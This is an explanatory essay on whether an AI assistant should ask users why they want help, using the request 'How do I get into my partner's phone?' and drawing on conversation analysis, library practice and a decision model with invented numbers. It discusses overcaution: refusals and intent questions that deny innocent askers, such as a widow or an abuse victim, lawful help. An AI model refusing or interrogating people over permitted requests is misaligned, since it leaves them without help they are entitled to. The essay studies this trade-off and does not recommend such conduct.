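# When asking people about their intent damages their trust

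## Questions about intent and the alternatives to asking

People often ask AI assistants for help without saying why they want it. The reason usually makes no difference to the answer, but someone with an ordinary need and someone who means harm can sometimes make the same request in the same words, and the assistant can't tell them apart. Asking about intent may prevent harm or lead to a better answer. It may also sound like an accusation, and the person may then reply guardedly, leave, or not come back. Librarians, crisis counsellors and therapists faced this difficulty long before chatbots existed, and much of the evidence on it comes from their work.

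*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a paper on how users perceive chatbots' built-in limits, counts a request as ambiguous if it could reasonably be read as either benign or malicious, depending on context. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades intent as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. Its examples of unclear intent include a request for code to get back into one's own account, since the same code could break into someone else's.

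### One request, four people

"How do I get into my partner's phone?" is ambiguous in this way. At least four people might type it.

A widow may want the photographs on her late husband's phone. Apple helps relatives with a dead customer's account, but only after verifying legal papers, generally a death certificate and sometimes a court order. It cannot remove the passcode without erasing the device. So she may be able to recover some of what he stored in his account even if the phone stays locked.

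Which?'s *Banking with dementia* describes how people can struggle to remember passwords and card PINs, bank online and pay bills as the condition advances. If someone caring for a partner with dementia is really trying to deal with an unpaid bill, the phone may be the wrong place to start. Alzheimer's Society's *Support with managing your money* points to power of attorney, which lets a person legally appoint someone to act for them.

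A victim of abuse may be right that the proof is on the abuser's phone. Safety Net, which advises advocates and lawyers on the misuse of technology in domestic violence, names the abusive person's devices as one source of evidence. It describes getting this evidence through discovery, in which the parties to a court case must share information, and through subpoenas to the companies that hold the data. If the victim opens the phone herself, she may break the law. The Scottish Women's Rights Centre says it is illegal to access someone's accounts or devices without permission, and WomensLaw, a US legal information site, lists the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Wiretap Act among the federal laws on computer crime.

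A controlling partner may want to read the other person's messages or follow their movements. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crime in England and Wales, treats monitoring a person through online communication tools or spyware as an example of controlling or coercive behaviour. That offence carries up to five years in prison, according to the CPS's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*.

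One person can fit more than one of these descriptions. The CPS notes that a suspect may present control over someone's daily life as in that person's best interests, so a controlling partner might call himself a carer and believe it. It also notes that victims may be unaware of the abuse or not ready to acknowledge it. A victim might say only that she wants to know what is going on, and a jealous partner would say the same.

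A phone maker, a bank or a court can provide much of what the widow, the carer and the victim need, and an assistant can tell them so without explaining how to bypass a phone's lock. Questions about the lethal dose of a medicine are harder in this respect, because a nurse and a person in despair who ask want the same figure, and no reply can give it only to the nurse.

### Preference, purpose and risk questions

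A clarifying question is any question an assistant asks, before or while answering, to learn something the request left out. A preference question is about what would make an answer suit the person, such as their budget or the level of detail they want: "Would you like every step, or just the name of the office to contact?" A purpose question is about why the person wants the answer or what they will do with it: "What do you need from the phone?" With a risk question, the assistant asks directly about danger to the person. The standard example is "Are you thinking of suicide?", and for the phone request it could be "Are you afraid of your partner?"

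These questions differ greatly in what a person can lose by answering honestly. Nobody loses help by saying they prefer the short version. A person asked about their purpose may suspect that some answers will end the conversation, and may start to work out which ones. A risk question touches on something painful, but it shows concern for the person, and a yes usually brings more attention, though on some services it can also bring the police. The setting also matters, because someone who calls a crisis line half expects to be asked about suicide, while someone who types a question about a phone doesn't expect to have to explain their marriage.

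For these reasons, a finding about one kind of question may not hold for another. If shoppers in an experiment welcomed questions about their budget, we would still not know how the widow would react to "What do you need from the phone?" Similarly, proof that asking about suicide does no harm would not show that asking "Why do you want to know?" is harmless.

People object to some questions about purpose more than others. A customer rarely minds when a shop assistant asks what they will use a laptop for, because the answer affects only which laptop the assistant recommends. With the phone request, the answer may determine whether the person gets help at all. An assistant can use the same words in both situations, so the person has to guess what their answer will affect.

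### The choices open to an assistant

An assistant that receives the phone request can answer in full, ask about the person's purpose, infer the likely purpose from the wording and context, give a cautious answer or refuse. A cautious answer helps with the ordinary reading of the request and leaves out what would mainly serve a harmful one, without asking about purpose.

| Choice | Sample reply to "How do I get into my partner's phone?" |
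|---|---|
| Answer in full | "It depends on the model. Here are the ways past the lock on each common phone, step by step, starting with the quickest." |
| Ask | "What do you need from the phone? The best route depends on that." |
| Infer, where the person has already mentioned a funeral | "I'm sorry about your husband. If it's an iPhone, Apple may be able to give you some of what he kept in his account. Have the death certificate ready, and don't reset the phone yet, because that erases it." |
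| Give a cautious answer | "I won't go into getting past the lock without your partner's agreement, but there are other routes. If your partner has died, the phone's maker may release some of the account to you. If illness is the problem, ask the bank about acting on their behalf. If you need proof of threats or tracking, save what is on your own phone, keep a dated log, and ask a lawyer how to obtain the rest." |
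| Refuse | "I can't help with getting into another person's phone." |

The full answer helps the controlling partner most, and it could lead the victim to commit an offence. The refusal doesn't help him, but it also doesn't tell the other three that a lawful route exists. The cautious answer points each of them to a lawful route. It advises the victim, as WomensLaw does, to take screenshots, record the date and time of each incident and alter nothing. It is also longer and somewhat awkward, since a widow must read past a sentence about threats to find the one meant for her.

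Every reply except a bare question rests on some inference about intent, even if only the guess that most people who ask are harmless, and wording alone can mislead. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) met this problem when they collected questions about abuse through technology from research papers and online forums for *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*. They wanted questions from survivors, but some posts seemed to come from abusers, and they flagged these as "potentially adversarial". One asked whether any spyware worked properly on recent iPhones. A frightened victim who wondered what might be on her own phone could have written something similar.

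An assistant can also combine the choices, for example by giving the cautious answer and adding, "If you'd like to tell me more, I can be more specific." The person then has some help and can ignore the invitation. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes a stricter sample instruction that tells models to ask one clarifying question if a request is ambiguous in a way that matters for safety, answer if it is clearly safe, and refuse if it is clearly harmful. Under that rule, a model can't give a cautious answer to an ambiguous request until the person has replied. The best choice depends on who is likely to be asking and what each reply would do for them, and one can write out this comparison in numbers. Developers also publish guidance, such as the revision that OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced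 in October 2026.

### Reasons that an assistant cannot check

Apple can verify a death certificate before it acts. An assistant usually has only the sentence "my husband died in March", which a controlling partner can type as easily as a widow. So when an assistant asks about purpose, it gets a claim and must still decide how far to believe it.

What people say about their intent can still be useful, because honest answers affect what would help them and some people with bad purposes state them openly. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) examines infidelity forums where users asked, for instance, how to read a wife's Facebook messages. Many described their situation in detail and admitted that they had already spied on their partner. But they could hope for sympathy from their readers, and might be less frank with an assistant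 that had just demanded a reason. Their posts also show that a long and painful story does not mean the purpose is harmless.

A question about intent is harder for an abuse victim than for a liar, who can answer with one invented sentence. The victim has to decide whether to tell a machine about the abuse, perhaps before she has told anyone else.

### Reported trust and trusting behaviour

"Trust" here can mean reported trust, which is what people say about their trust, usually on a scale, or trusting behaviour, such as staying in the conversation, disclosing something about their situation, feelings or plans, relying on the answer, or coming back another day. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish similarly between perceived and demonstrated trust, and point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. The widow might find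 the assistant's question insulting, say so in a survey, and answer it anyway because she has nowhere else to go. Another person might close the window and never see the survey, so a study that relied on ratings alone would miss the loss of trust.

Some studies measure both self-reported trust and behaviour. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants rated how much they trusted an AI system and then played a game with it for money. Each began with 100 points and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI decided how much to give back. The number of points sent was the behavioural measure of trust. Participants had something at stake, but risking a few points is very different from telling a chatbot that one's husband is violent. Behavioural measures are also uncommon in some fields. *Would You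 Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust and the unease that almost-human machines can cause, counted 46 studies that used self-report alone and seven that used actual decisions or actions.

More trust is not always better. A person who follows an AI's wrong answer is showing trust, and so is a controlling partner who comes back for more advice. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, argues that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgment, and that researchers should distinguish between trust, reliance and dependency.

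### How a question can lose trust

Asking people about their intent damages trust most obviously by making them feel accused. A widow who reads "What do you need from the phone?" may conclude that the assistant suspects her of snooping. Being believed matters a lot to people with something difficult to say. Safety Net tells lawyers and police that victims are more likely to hand over important evidence, including embarrassing material, when they feel believed.

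A question about intent can also make people feel watched, even if they don't feel blamed. It reminds them that something is assessing their words and may be storing them. For a victim of abuse, the person watching may be a partner in the next room. The Scottish Women's Rights Centre lets visitors leave its website immediately by pressing Escape, but a chat window keeps its history unless someone deletes it. Asking about her purpose invites her to type into that window what she would least want her partner to find.

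Fear of consequences is about what may happen after the conversation. The carer may worry that the bank will freeze an account if he admits to using his wife's PIN. The victim has more to fear. Safety Net warns that abusers may step up their monitoring or violence when they learn that a victim is documenting what they do. The controlling partner may fear consequences too, but most people would count it as a success if a question drove him away for that reason.

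Some people also leave because answering is too much work, whatever they think of the question. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps survivors of image-based sexual abuse draft a police report. Its designers chose simple language and short questions because they feared that long text would overwhelm people and make them give up. The chatbot still asks where the survivor is, where and when the incident took place, and when she discovered it. The answers have plain uses. Her location, for example, determines which police contact details she needs.

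The right remedy depends on why the question put the person off. Gentler wording may make the question sound less accusatory, but it doesn't stop other people from reading the chat history on a shared phone, and a polite explanation of why the assistant is asking gives the person more to read. A record that someone left after a question doesn't show which of these problems made them leave.

### What each kind of evidence can show

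Recordings of conversation show how people respond immediately to a question, including pauses and changes of subject, but what they felt has to be interpreted. Library practice and crisis counsellor training reflect what experienced people believe works, not measured effects. Data from crisis lines cover real emergencies, but only among people who had already decided to seek help. In motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people talk themselves into a change, researchers code sessions line by line to see what clients say after a question or after a reflection, a statement that gives back what the listener understood. Any link they find need not be causal, since counsellors may ask more questions of clients who say little. Interviews and surveys can reveal motives that recordings don't contain, such as fear of being reported, but they depend on memory and on people's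 willingness to talk. Experiments that randomly assign users to different replies give the best evidence of cause, but they usually involve invented tasks with little at stake. Tests of models show what an assistant does with a given request, but very little about how a person would react. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), for example, the test conversations begin with a request that looks harmful, and the user's later turns follow set types, such as explaining a legitimate purpose or complaining that the model is too cautious, so the user cannot take offence and leave. Scoring can also hide a loss of trust. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) counts a reply as appropriate if it helps with the benign reading or if it asks a clarifying question without refusing, so a model gets the same mark for answering a well-meaning user as for questioning her motives.

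## Recorded conversation and library practice: why "why" sounds like a challenge

Conversation analysis is the study of recorded talk that would have happened anyway, such as a family dinner or a visit to a clinic. Researchers transcribe the recordings, timing pauses to a tenth of a second and marking volume, stretched sounds and overlapping speech. They collect many instances of one kind of turn, such as refusing an offer, and look at what people say just before and after it. The reply is evidence of how the other person took the turn. If someone asks "Why are you wearing that?" and hears "What's wrong with it?", the question came across as criticism, whatever the asker meant.

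Recordings also preserve details that people forget. Potter and Hepburn (2019) point out in *Shaming interrogatives* that people are bad at recalling stress, tone and word order, and these can determine whether a question hurts.

### What a why-question implies

Bolden and Robinson (2011), in *Soliciting accounts with why-interrogatives in conversation*, argue that someone who asks "Why did you do that?" shows that they lack an explanation and that the other person may have one. The asker also shows that they know enough about the conduct to find it odd, and treats it as contrary to common sense and so as inappropriate or unwarranted. People therefore often use "why" when they complain, criticise or blame.

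In *To err is human but to persist is diabolical*, Stivers, Chalfoun and Rossi (2024) analyse a short exchange between a married couple, Jill and Chan, that shows both sides. At the end of dinner, Jill quietly asks Chan if he wants to walk that night. After 0.4 seconds he murmurs a no. He could give a reason in the next 0.8 seconds but doesn't, and Jill says, "Why not." Half a second later Chan says, quickly, that he has to fix a computer. After more than a second of silence, Jill tells him it's his fault.

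Jill may not have known about the computer, so she may really have wanted the information. But she also treated a plain no as insufficient. Stivers and colleagues class "Why not?" as a challenge, stronger than a nudge such as "Come on" and weaker than an open rebuke such as "Stop talking". Chan's answer suits a challenge, because he says he *has* to do something else rather than that he would prefer to stay in. Earlier research that Stivers and colleagues cite found that people accept a competing obligation more readily than an excuse about motives. Jill still goes on to blame him.

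The exchange belongs to a collection of 103 moments, from American English and Italian conversations, in which someone departed from what others could expect, for instance by refusing an offer or ignoring a question. Others reproached the person in 7 of the 34 cases (21%) where the person gave an explanation at the time, and in 55 of the 69 (80%) where they didn't. The researchers deliberately gathered extra reproaches, so these percentages don't show how common reproaches are in daily life. The gap does suggest that people who offer a reason early avoid much criticism.

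It also suggests why a request for a reason can feel like an accusation. People tend to volunteer a reason when they know they are doing something that needs one. The widow who types "How do I get into my partner's phone?" may not think her request needs one. If the assistant replies "Why do you want to get in?", she learns that she has to defend it.

Antaki, Richardson and colleagues (2015), in *Police interviews with vulnerable people alleging sexual assault*, test for this kind of hidden criticism by imagining the same question about conduct that nobody would find strange. It would be bizarre to ask a victim why she screamed and fought, but "Why didn't you scream?" sounds natural, and it implies that she should have. The phone request gives a similar result. "Why do you want to get into your own phone?" sounds odd, while "Why do you want to get into your partner's phone?" doesn't, which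 means that the second question carries some doubt about the request.

### Questions that don't ask

Potter and Hepburn summarise the linguist Koshik's work on questions that people use to challenge each other, such as "How would I know?", which conveys "I wouldn't know". Similarly, an assistant that writes "Why would you need to get into your partner's phone?" may convey that nobody would need to. According to Koshik's *Beyond Rhetorical Questions* (2005), how we understand such a question depends partly on the setting and on how knowledgeable the asker is known to be. For example, a teacher who asks one about a student's sentence may be prompting the student to correct it.

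An assistant's question can sound like a challenge even without the word "why". Potter and Hepburn studied nearly 100 mealtimes that seven British families had filmed, and picked out moments when a parent said "What are you doing?" or "What did I say?" to a misbehaving child. The parents were drawing attention to the behaviour and to the fact that the child was doing it knowingly, rather than seeking information. "What are you trying to do?" is a similar question. An assistant could ask it of someone with a broken spreadsheet without causing offence, but after the phone request it could easily sound like the parents' questions.

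### Putting the question off

Speakers seem to know that asking for reasons can offend. In both English and Russian, they tend to delay such a question when it would be critical of the other person, which gives that person time to explain unprompted. Those who don't delay come across as harsher. Conversation analysts call an action "dispreferred" if people typically delay or soften it. The term describes a pattern in talk, not what anyone privately wants.

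People also seek reasons indirectly. In another of Stivers and colleagues' recordings, Gio offers his housemate Lance a drink, and Lance declines without saying why. Gio checks by asking whether he doesn't want one, which is a common way to invite an explanation, but Lance just says no. A third housemate, Judy, then asks "Why not?", and Lance asks whether he needs to have a drink. Neither question got a reason, but only Judy's direct one started an argument.

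Health professionals in Dutch clinics for newborns take similar care with a question about intent. They see parents two, four and eight weeks after the birth, and vaccination doesn't start before the eighth week. Prettner, te Molder and Robinson (2025), in *The delicate situation of childhood vaccination*, analysed 62 filmed visits and concluded that asking parents whether they intend to vaccinate is dispreferred. The professionals routinely ask, but in two-thirds of the visits they led in with at least one preliminary exchange, according to Prettner's doctoral thesis, *Shots at stake* (2025). Some parents announced their decision at this stage, so the professional didn't have to ask. When professionals asked directly, they softened the question, for example by mentioning the benefits of vaccination.

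When parents said yes, the visit moved on, but when they said no, the professional usually did at least two of three things: ask for the reason, warn about the consequences, and leave open the possibility that they might change their minds later. So parents had to defend their answer only when it was unwelcome.

Gentle wording didn't get many parents to talk about their doubts, either. VU Amsterdam's *More opportunities for questions or doubts about vaccination at Well-Baby Clinic* (2025) reports that parents at the regular clinics hardly ever voiced questions or concerns, even when professionals invited them. Most took "How do you stand on vaccinations?" as a request to choose yes or no. An earlier analysis of 15 home visits by a single nurse, summarised by The Communication Initiative, found that parents who were asked "Have you already thought about vaccination?" tried to show that they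 were good parents. The widow and the controlling partner might both respond to "What do you need from the phone?" by trying to show that they are good spouses, which wouldn't help the assistant tell them apart.

Some Dutch nurses avoid this difficulty by raising likely worries themselves. *Pre-empting concerns about child vaccination*, a study of 41 home visits recorded in 2024, describes how they did this with the newly introduced rotavirus vaccine. An assistant does something similar when it gives a cautious answer that covers bereavement, illness and abuse without asking which applies. The recordings can't show whether more parents agree to vaccinate as a result. Prettner's team has also turned its findings into a training course for professionals, but as of March 2025 the team had not tested whether the course increased parents' trust.

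### "I'm just trying to understand"

Police interviews give some evidence that a friendly preface may not stop "why" from sounding accusing. Official guidance for interviewing vulnerable witnesses in England and Wales warns that "why" questions tend to make people feel blamed, much as some crisis lines warn their counsellors. It tells officers to present any inconsistency as something they themselves find puzzling. Antaki and colleagues examined how officers from one English force applied this advice in 19 recorded interviews with people with intellectual disabilities who had reported rape or sexual assault.

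The officers mostly followed the guidance. One explained that she needed to picture an event to be sure she understood it, then asked for a physical detail, and the researchers judged that she had avoided any suggestion of suspicion. But most officers also strayed at some point into questioning what the complainant had done or failed to do, and a similar preface didn't help there. One officer told a woman that she was just trying to understand why the woman hadn't walked away from the man. The woman was silent for almost ten seconds, then said she didn't know.

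We expect people to know their own reasons, so "I don't know" sounds like an admission, and a defence lawyer could use it against the complainant in court. Users of an assistant may also find it hard to put a reason into words, and their vagueness could look like evasion. The comparison between complainants and users is limited, because the complainants' disabilities probably made these questions harder for them, and the study had no comparison group without disabilities.

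The officers could probably have given a better explanation than "I'm just trying to understand", which doesn't explain why a sympathetic officer might ask a hostile-sounding question. Antaki and colleagues think the officers were anticipating what the defence would ask at trial, and a complainant who knew this could see why they were asking. The researchers recommend that, before starting such questions, officers explain why they are asking them and that some may seem hostile. They also recommend avoiding "why didn't you" and "how come you didn't" altogether.

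### The librarian's version of the problem

Librarians have long had innocent reasons to ask why someone wants information. A person who asks for "something on divorce" may want court forms, a picture book for a worried child, or statistics for an essay, which are in different parts of the building. Librarians work out what the person needs in a conversation called the reference interview. Le Moyne College Library's *Library Services Student Assistant Guide* breaks it into steps such as paraphrasing the request, asking open questions and verifying the result, and says student staff may not need every step.

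A patron's reasons can often clarify a request, yet librarians often hear that they should avoid asking "Why do you want this information?" Dewdney and Michell (1997) start from this conflict in *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*. The question is ambiguous. The librarian means "Tell me, so that I can look in the right place", but the patron may hear "What business is it of yours to want this?", because nothing in the wording connects the reason to the search. *Real Questions, Real Needs* (2005), a reader's summary of the article, says that patrons may find the question intrusive and respond with hostility. Another summary, *Article #1* (2010), says that they may ignore it or become upset. Dewdney and Michell base their case on theory from fields such as linguistics and philosophy, so it explains how offence can arise but not how often it does.

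They propose two remedies: librarians can say why they are asking, or they can use neutral questions.

Librarians can show patrons how a question relates to their request by explaining why they are asking it. "Court forms and children's books are on different floors, so what is it for?" is still a question about purpose, but the patron can see that the librarian is asking in order to choose a floor, not to learn about their marriage. The explanation has to be specific. "So that I can help you better" could precede almost any question, as could the officer's "I'm just trying to understand".

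Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney set out neutral questioning in 1986, contrasting it with closed questions, which allow only answers such as yes or no, or this or that. Radford (2007), in a handout on library research, gives the example of a librarian who asks whether someone wants "the Trenton or Washington representatives". A closed question is quick to answer, but it works only if the librarian has guessed the possible answers correctly. Neutral questions are open and follow a simple account of why people look for information. Something happens in a person's life (the situation), they find they can't go on without knowing or understanding something (the gap), and they hope the answer will let them do something (the use). The librarian asks about one of these and lets the patron describe it in their own words.

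An assistant could rewrite a purpose question about the phone in each of these ways:

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare "why" | "Why do you want to get into your partner's phone?" |
| With a reason | "Phone makers and banks have separate procedures for when someone has died and when someone is ill. What do you need from the phone, so I can point you to the right one?" |
| Situation | "What's happened that means you need to get into it?" |
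| Gap | "What have you tried so far, and where did you get stuck?" |
| Use | "What would getting into the phone let you do?" |

The gap question probably sounds least like an accusation, because it assumes the person has a practical problem. It may also bring out the circumstances indirectly. The widow might reply that her husband never told her the passcode and Apple requires paperwork. A controlling partner might reply that his wife changed her passcode last week, revealing more than he intended. But the question also sounds like an offer to get past the lock, and an assistant that is unwilling to do that would mislead people by asking it.

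Asking about the situation lets a victim of abuse describe what is wrong, although she may not want to type it into a chat window. With a closed question such as "Has your partner died, or are they unwell?", she would have to disclose much less, but neither option fits her case, and a controlling partner could use either one as an acceptable excuse.

"What would getting into the phone let you do?" is still a question about purpose. Dervin and Dewdney's questions are neutral because the librarian doesn't presuppose the answer, but open wording doesn't change what a person could lose by answering honestly. A library patron usually has nothing to lose, while someone asking for help getting into a phone could lose that help.

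The same difficulty limits how much giving a reason can help. An assistant can honestly say that the route depends on whether the owner has died or is ill. But if it is asking mainly because the person might be a stalker, it has no explanation that is both true and reassuring. "Some people who ask this want to spy on their partner" is honest, but it states the accusation that the explanation was meant to remove. Citing procedures to hide that motive would be deceptive, and people who noticed would have good reason to trust the assistant less.

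The Le Moyne guide suggests a gentler way to begin: paraphrasing what patrons say without adding any thoughts or questions. This is close to the reflections that therapists use. A paraphrase spoken warmly across a desk shows that the librarian was listening, but "So you want to get into your partner's phone" on a screen might read more like an accusation.

### From people to machines

All of this evidence comes from conversations between people, and some of it will carry over to assistants better than the rest. The people in the recordings couldn't easily leave. Chan was at home with his wife, the complainants were in a police station, and the parents had brought a baby to be examined. Someone using a chatbot can close the window in a second, and these studies don't show how many would. Library research has a similar gap. White's *Questions in Reference Interviews* classified 610 questions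 from interviews that came before a literature search, and most of its analysis was of individual questions rather than whole interviews. That kind of classification describes what librarians ask, but not whether patrons came back.

Timing also works differently for an assistant. Jill waited 0.8 seconds before she asked "Why not", and Chan could have explained in that time. An assistant's pause means only that the reply is loading. The closest it can come to waiting is to help first and ask afterwards, or to leave the question out and see whether the person says more. Text also has no tone of voice, so readers have to imagine one, and an anxious reader may imagine an unkind one.

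It is harder to say whether a question means the same thing when a machine asks it. Koshik points out that the asker's known authority affects how we take a question. Someone who feels that a program has no standing to disapprove of them may shrug off a "why" that would sting from a librarian, but someone who remembers that the program can refuse them or keep a record may still feel challenged. Antaki and colleagues, however, hold that the blame in a why-question comes from its conventional meaning, whatever the people involved think or feel. If they are right, an assistant that asks "Why do you want to get into your partner's phone?" will sound as critical as a person would, and a polite preface will do little to change that.

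## A decision model for asking, inferring and answering cautiously

Whether an assistant should ask "What do you need from the phone?" depends partly on what it would do with the reply. If it would give the widow and the controlling partner the same answer anyway, the question only wastes their time. Decision theorists call the expected gain from learning something before acting the value of information. It equals the expected result of the best action after hearing the reply, averaged over the possible replies, minus the expected result of the best action now. A question is worth asking only if this value is greater than the harm done by asking.

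*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests how well AI agents question the people they help. It measures the value of a hidden fact by the regret that planning without it can cause. The test includes control facts that don't change which plan is best, so learning them doesn't make the agent more useful.

### From calendars to clarifying questions

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to LookOut, a program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz scored each option by adding its value if the person wanted the service to its value if they didn't, each weighted by its probability. A question usually bothers someone with no meeting to arrange less than an unwanted calendar does, but someone with a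 meeting to arrange would rather the program acted without asking. This produces two probability thresholds, and LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between them and acted above the higher one.

Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week, much as a cautious answer covers several possible situations. But people lost almost nothing by ignoring LookOut's questions, whereas a widow who ignores an assistant's question gets no answer to her own. LookOut's animated character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, and people could still open the calendar themselves.

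Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used expected value to choose between questions. Suppose someone on a forum wants help with settings on Ubuntu, an operating system. It's useful to ask which version they have, but not to ask about their wifi card, because the answer probably won't matter, or whether they have one exact version, because "no" reveals so little. To score a question, they multiplied the probability of each possible answer by how useful the post would be with that answer added, then summed the results. They trained a neural network to estimate both quantities from about 77,000 forum posts, each with a question and its answer. By this standard, an assistant that won't explain how to bypass a lock has no reason to ask how long the passcode is.

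More recent methods have language models estimate these values during a conversation. Dong, Hu and colleagues (*Value of Information*, 2026) subtract a fixed penalty for each question and stop asking when no question's expected benefit exceeds it. They warn that frequent or intrusive questions can erode trust, but their method gives "Are you afraid of your partner?" the same penalty as "Window or aisle?"

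*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on simulated household tasks. The method satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Its theory assumes that users reply when asked and that user and assistant want the same outcome. These assumptions may not hold for the phone request, because the widow may leave instead of answering and the controlling partner may lie.

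### Scoring the phone request

A small model can include both problems. Its numbers are invented, so it can show how the considerations interact but not how often people really leave or lie. It treats a reply as a policy towards everyone who might send the same message. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its AI model should behave, similarly recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the message.

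Let p be the share of askers who are harmful, q the share of innocent askers who leave when asked about their purpose, and l the share of harmful askers who give a false innocent reason and get the full answer. The outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Innocent asker | Harmful asker |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the full answer | 1 | −50 |
| Gets the cautious answer | 0.7 | −5 |
| Leaves when asked | −0.2 | 0 |
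| Stays but doesn't lie | 1 | 0 |

The cautious answer leaves out the steps but still does some harm. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, concludes that keeping an answer general doesn't reliably make it safe.

The average score for each choice is then:

- Full answer: (1 − p) − 50p
- Cautious answer: 0.7(1 − p) − 5p
- Asking: (1 − p)(1 − 1.2q) − 50pl

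The 1.2 appears because an innocent asker who leaves misses an answer worth 1 and is also 0.2 worse off.

Suppose that 1% of askers are harmful and 20% of innocent askers leave when asked about their intent. Of 1,000 askers, 10 are harmful, and the question drives away 198 of the 990 innocent ones. The full answer scores 0.49, the cautious answer scores 0.643, and asking about intent scores 0.7524 − 0.5l, where l is the share of harmful askers who lie successfully. Asking therefore beats the cautious answer only if l is below about 22%.

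An assistant that knew every asker's intent would score 0.99, by giving every innocent asker the full answer and every harmful one nothing. That is 0.347 more than the cautious answer scores, and no question about purpose could add more than that. People leaving reduces this gain by 0.238, so even a little lying is enough to remove the rest. If more than about 29% of innocent askers left, asking would score below the cautious answer even if nobody lied.

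If a refusal leaves an innocent asker as badly off as walking away would, it scores poorly (−0.198) and beats the cautious answer only when more than about 15% of askers are harmful.

### What false reasons do

If 80% of harmful askers lie, asking scores 0.352. Reducing q cannot make asking the better choice, because even if every innocent asker stayed, it would score 0.59, which is less than the cautious answer. Librarians' remedies, such as explaining the question, mainly reduce the number of people who take offence, and they may also make lying easier. For example, if an assistant mentions procedures for death and illness, the controlling partner learns which two reasons to give.

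Economists have studied when to believe claims that nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed that, in a certain sense, messages are more informative when the sender's and receiver's preferences are more alike. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, but that talk is useless between people with directly opposed interests. The widow says she is bereaved because she wants the assistant to know who she is, and the controlling partner says the same because he wants it to mistake him for her.

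*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models communication when the risk of a penalty, the effort of faking evidence or a dislike of lying discourages people from lying. The stronger the deterrent, the closer messages come to the truth. Forging a death certificate for Apple, for example, is much harder than typing a false sentence. In Kartik's model, nearly all senders exaggerate, including those with a fairly strong case, because the receiver expects exaggeration and would undervalue the plain truth. A widow who senses that an assistant hears many sad stories might likewise feel she has to describe the funeral.

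An assistant doesn't have to believe what it hears. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set out a well-known result that information can't lower the expected score of someone who responds to it in the best way, as long as asking for it changes only what they know. Neither condition holds in the model, because the question drives people away and the assistant gives the full answer to anyone who offers an innocent reason.

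Suppose instead that the assistant weighs the reasons properly. If 20% of innocent askers leave and 80% of harmful ones lie, 792 innocent people and 8 harmful ones give an innocent reason. Of that group, 1% is harmful, the same share as before the question. The assistant has therefore learned nothing from the innocent reason and should give this group the cautious answer. Its score is then about 0.475, well below the 0.643 for answering cautiously at once, because 198 innocent people left without an answer. With this much lying, asking and then answering cautiously would score higher only if about 1% or fewer of the innocent askers left.

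A liar arguably deserves much of the blame. Anthropic takes this view, and holds that unverified reasons can shift responsibility to the person who gives them as well as make a harmless reading more likely. The scores above include the damage to the phone's owner, which is the same whoever is to blame. Whether to give less weight to harm obtained by lying is a moral question that the scores can't settle. At half weight, asking would beat the cautious answer as long as no more than about 44% of harmful askers lied.

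### Helping first

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that when simulated users could correct a wrong answer, asking first was often no better than acting and being corrected. An assistant can do something similar with the phone request by giving the cautious answer and inviting the person to say more. If nobody leaves because of the invitation, and half of the innocent askers accept it and get the full answer, this approach scores 0.7915 − 0.45l, where l is now the share of harmful askers who use the invitation to lie.

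However many people lie, that is better than a bare question, because innocent people who say nothing more still get a useful reply. But harmful askers can still give false reasons, and if more than about a third of them got the full answer this way, the assistant would do better to give the cautious answer and stick to it.

### When context makes asking unnecessary

Someone who has spent ten minutes asking about probate and funeral costs is less likely to be a stalker than someone who opens with the phone request. If context like this lowers p to 0.001, the full answer scores about 0.95 and nothing else comes close. Asking would beat it only if fewer than about 4% of innocent askers left, even with no lying at all. The table shows how the scores change with the share of harmful askers, with q still at 0.2:

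| Harmful askers | Full answer | Cautious answer | Asking, nobody lies | Asking, 80% lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.949 | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.719 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.490 | 0.643 | 0.752 | 0.352 |
| 1 in 20 | −1.550 | 0.415 | 0.722 | −1.278 |

The full answer is better than the cautious one when fewer than about 1 in 150 askers are harmful. This supports inferring intent, since good evidence of purpose already in the conversation lets the assistant help without questioning anyone. The threshold falls as the potential harm rises. If the full answer did more than about 333 units of harm instead of 50, and the cautious answer still did a tenth as much, the cautious answer would be better even if only 1 in 1,000 askers were harmful. Anthropic similarly holds that an assistant should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others.

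Inference works only if the assistant can tell the two groups apart, and instructing it to be careful may not help much. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 language models the same requests under different standing instructions. The instructions mainly changed how willing the models were to refuse. They had smaller and less consistent effects on how well the models distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones. Models told to clarify ambiguous requests were slightly worse at this than models told to answer directly.

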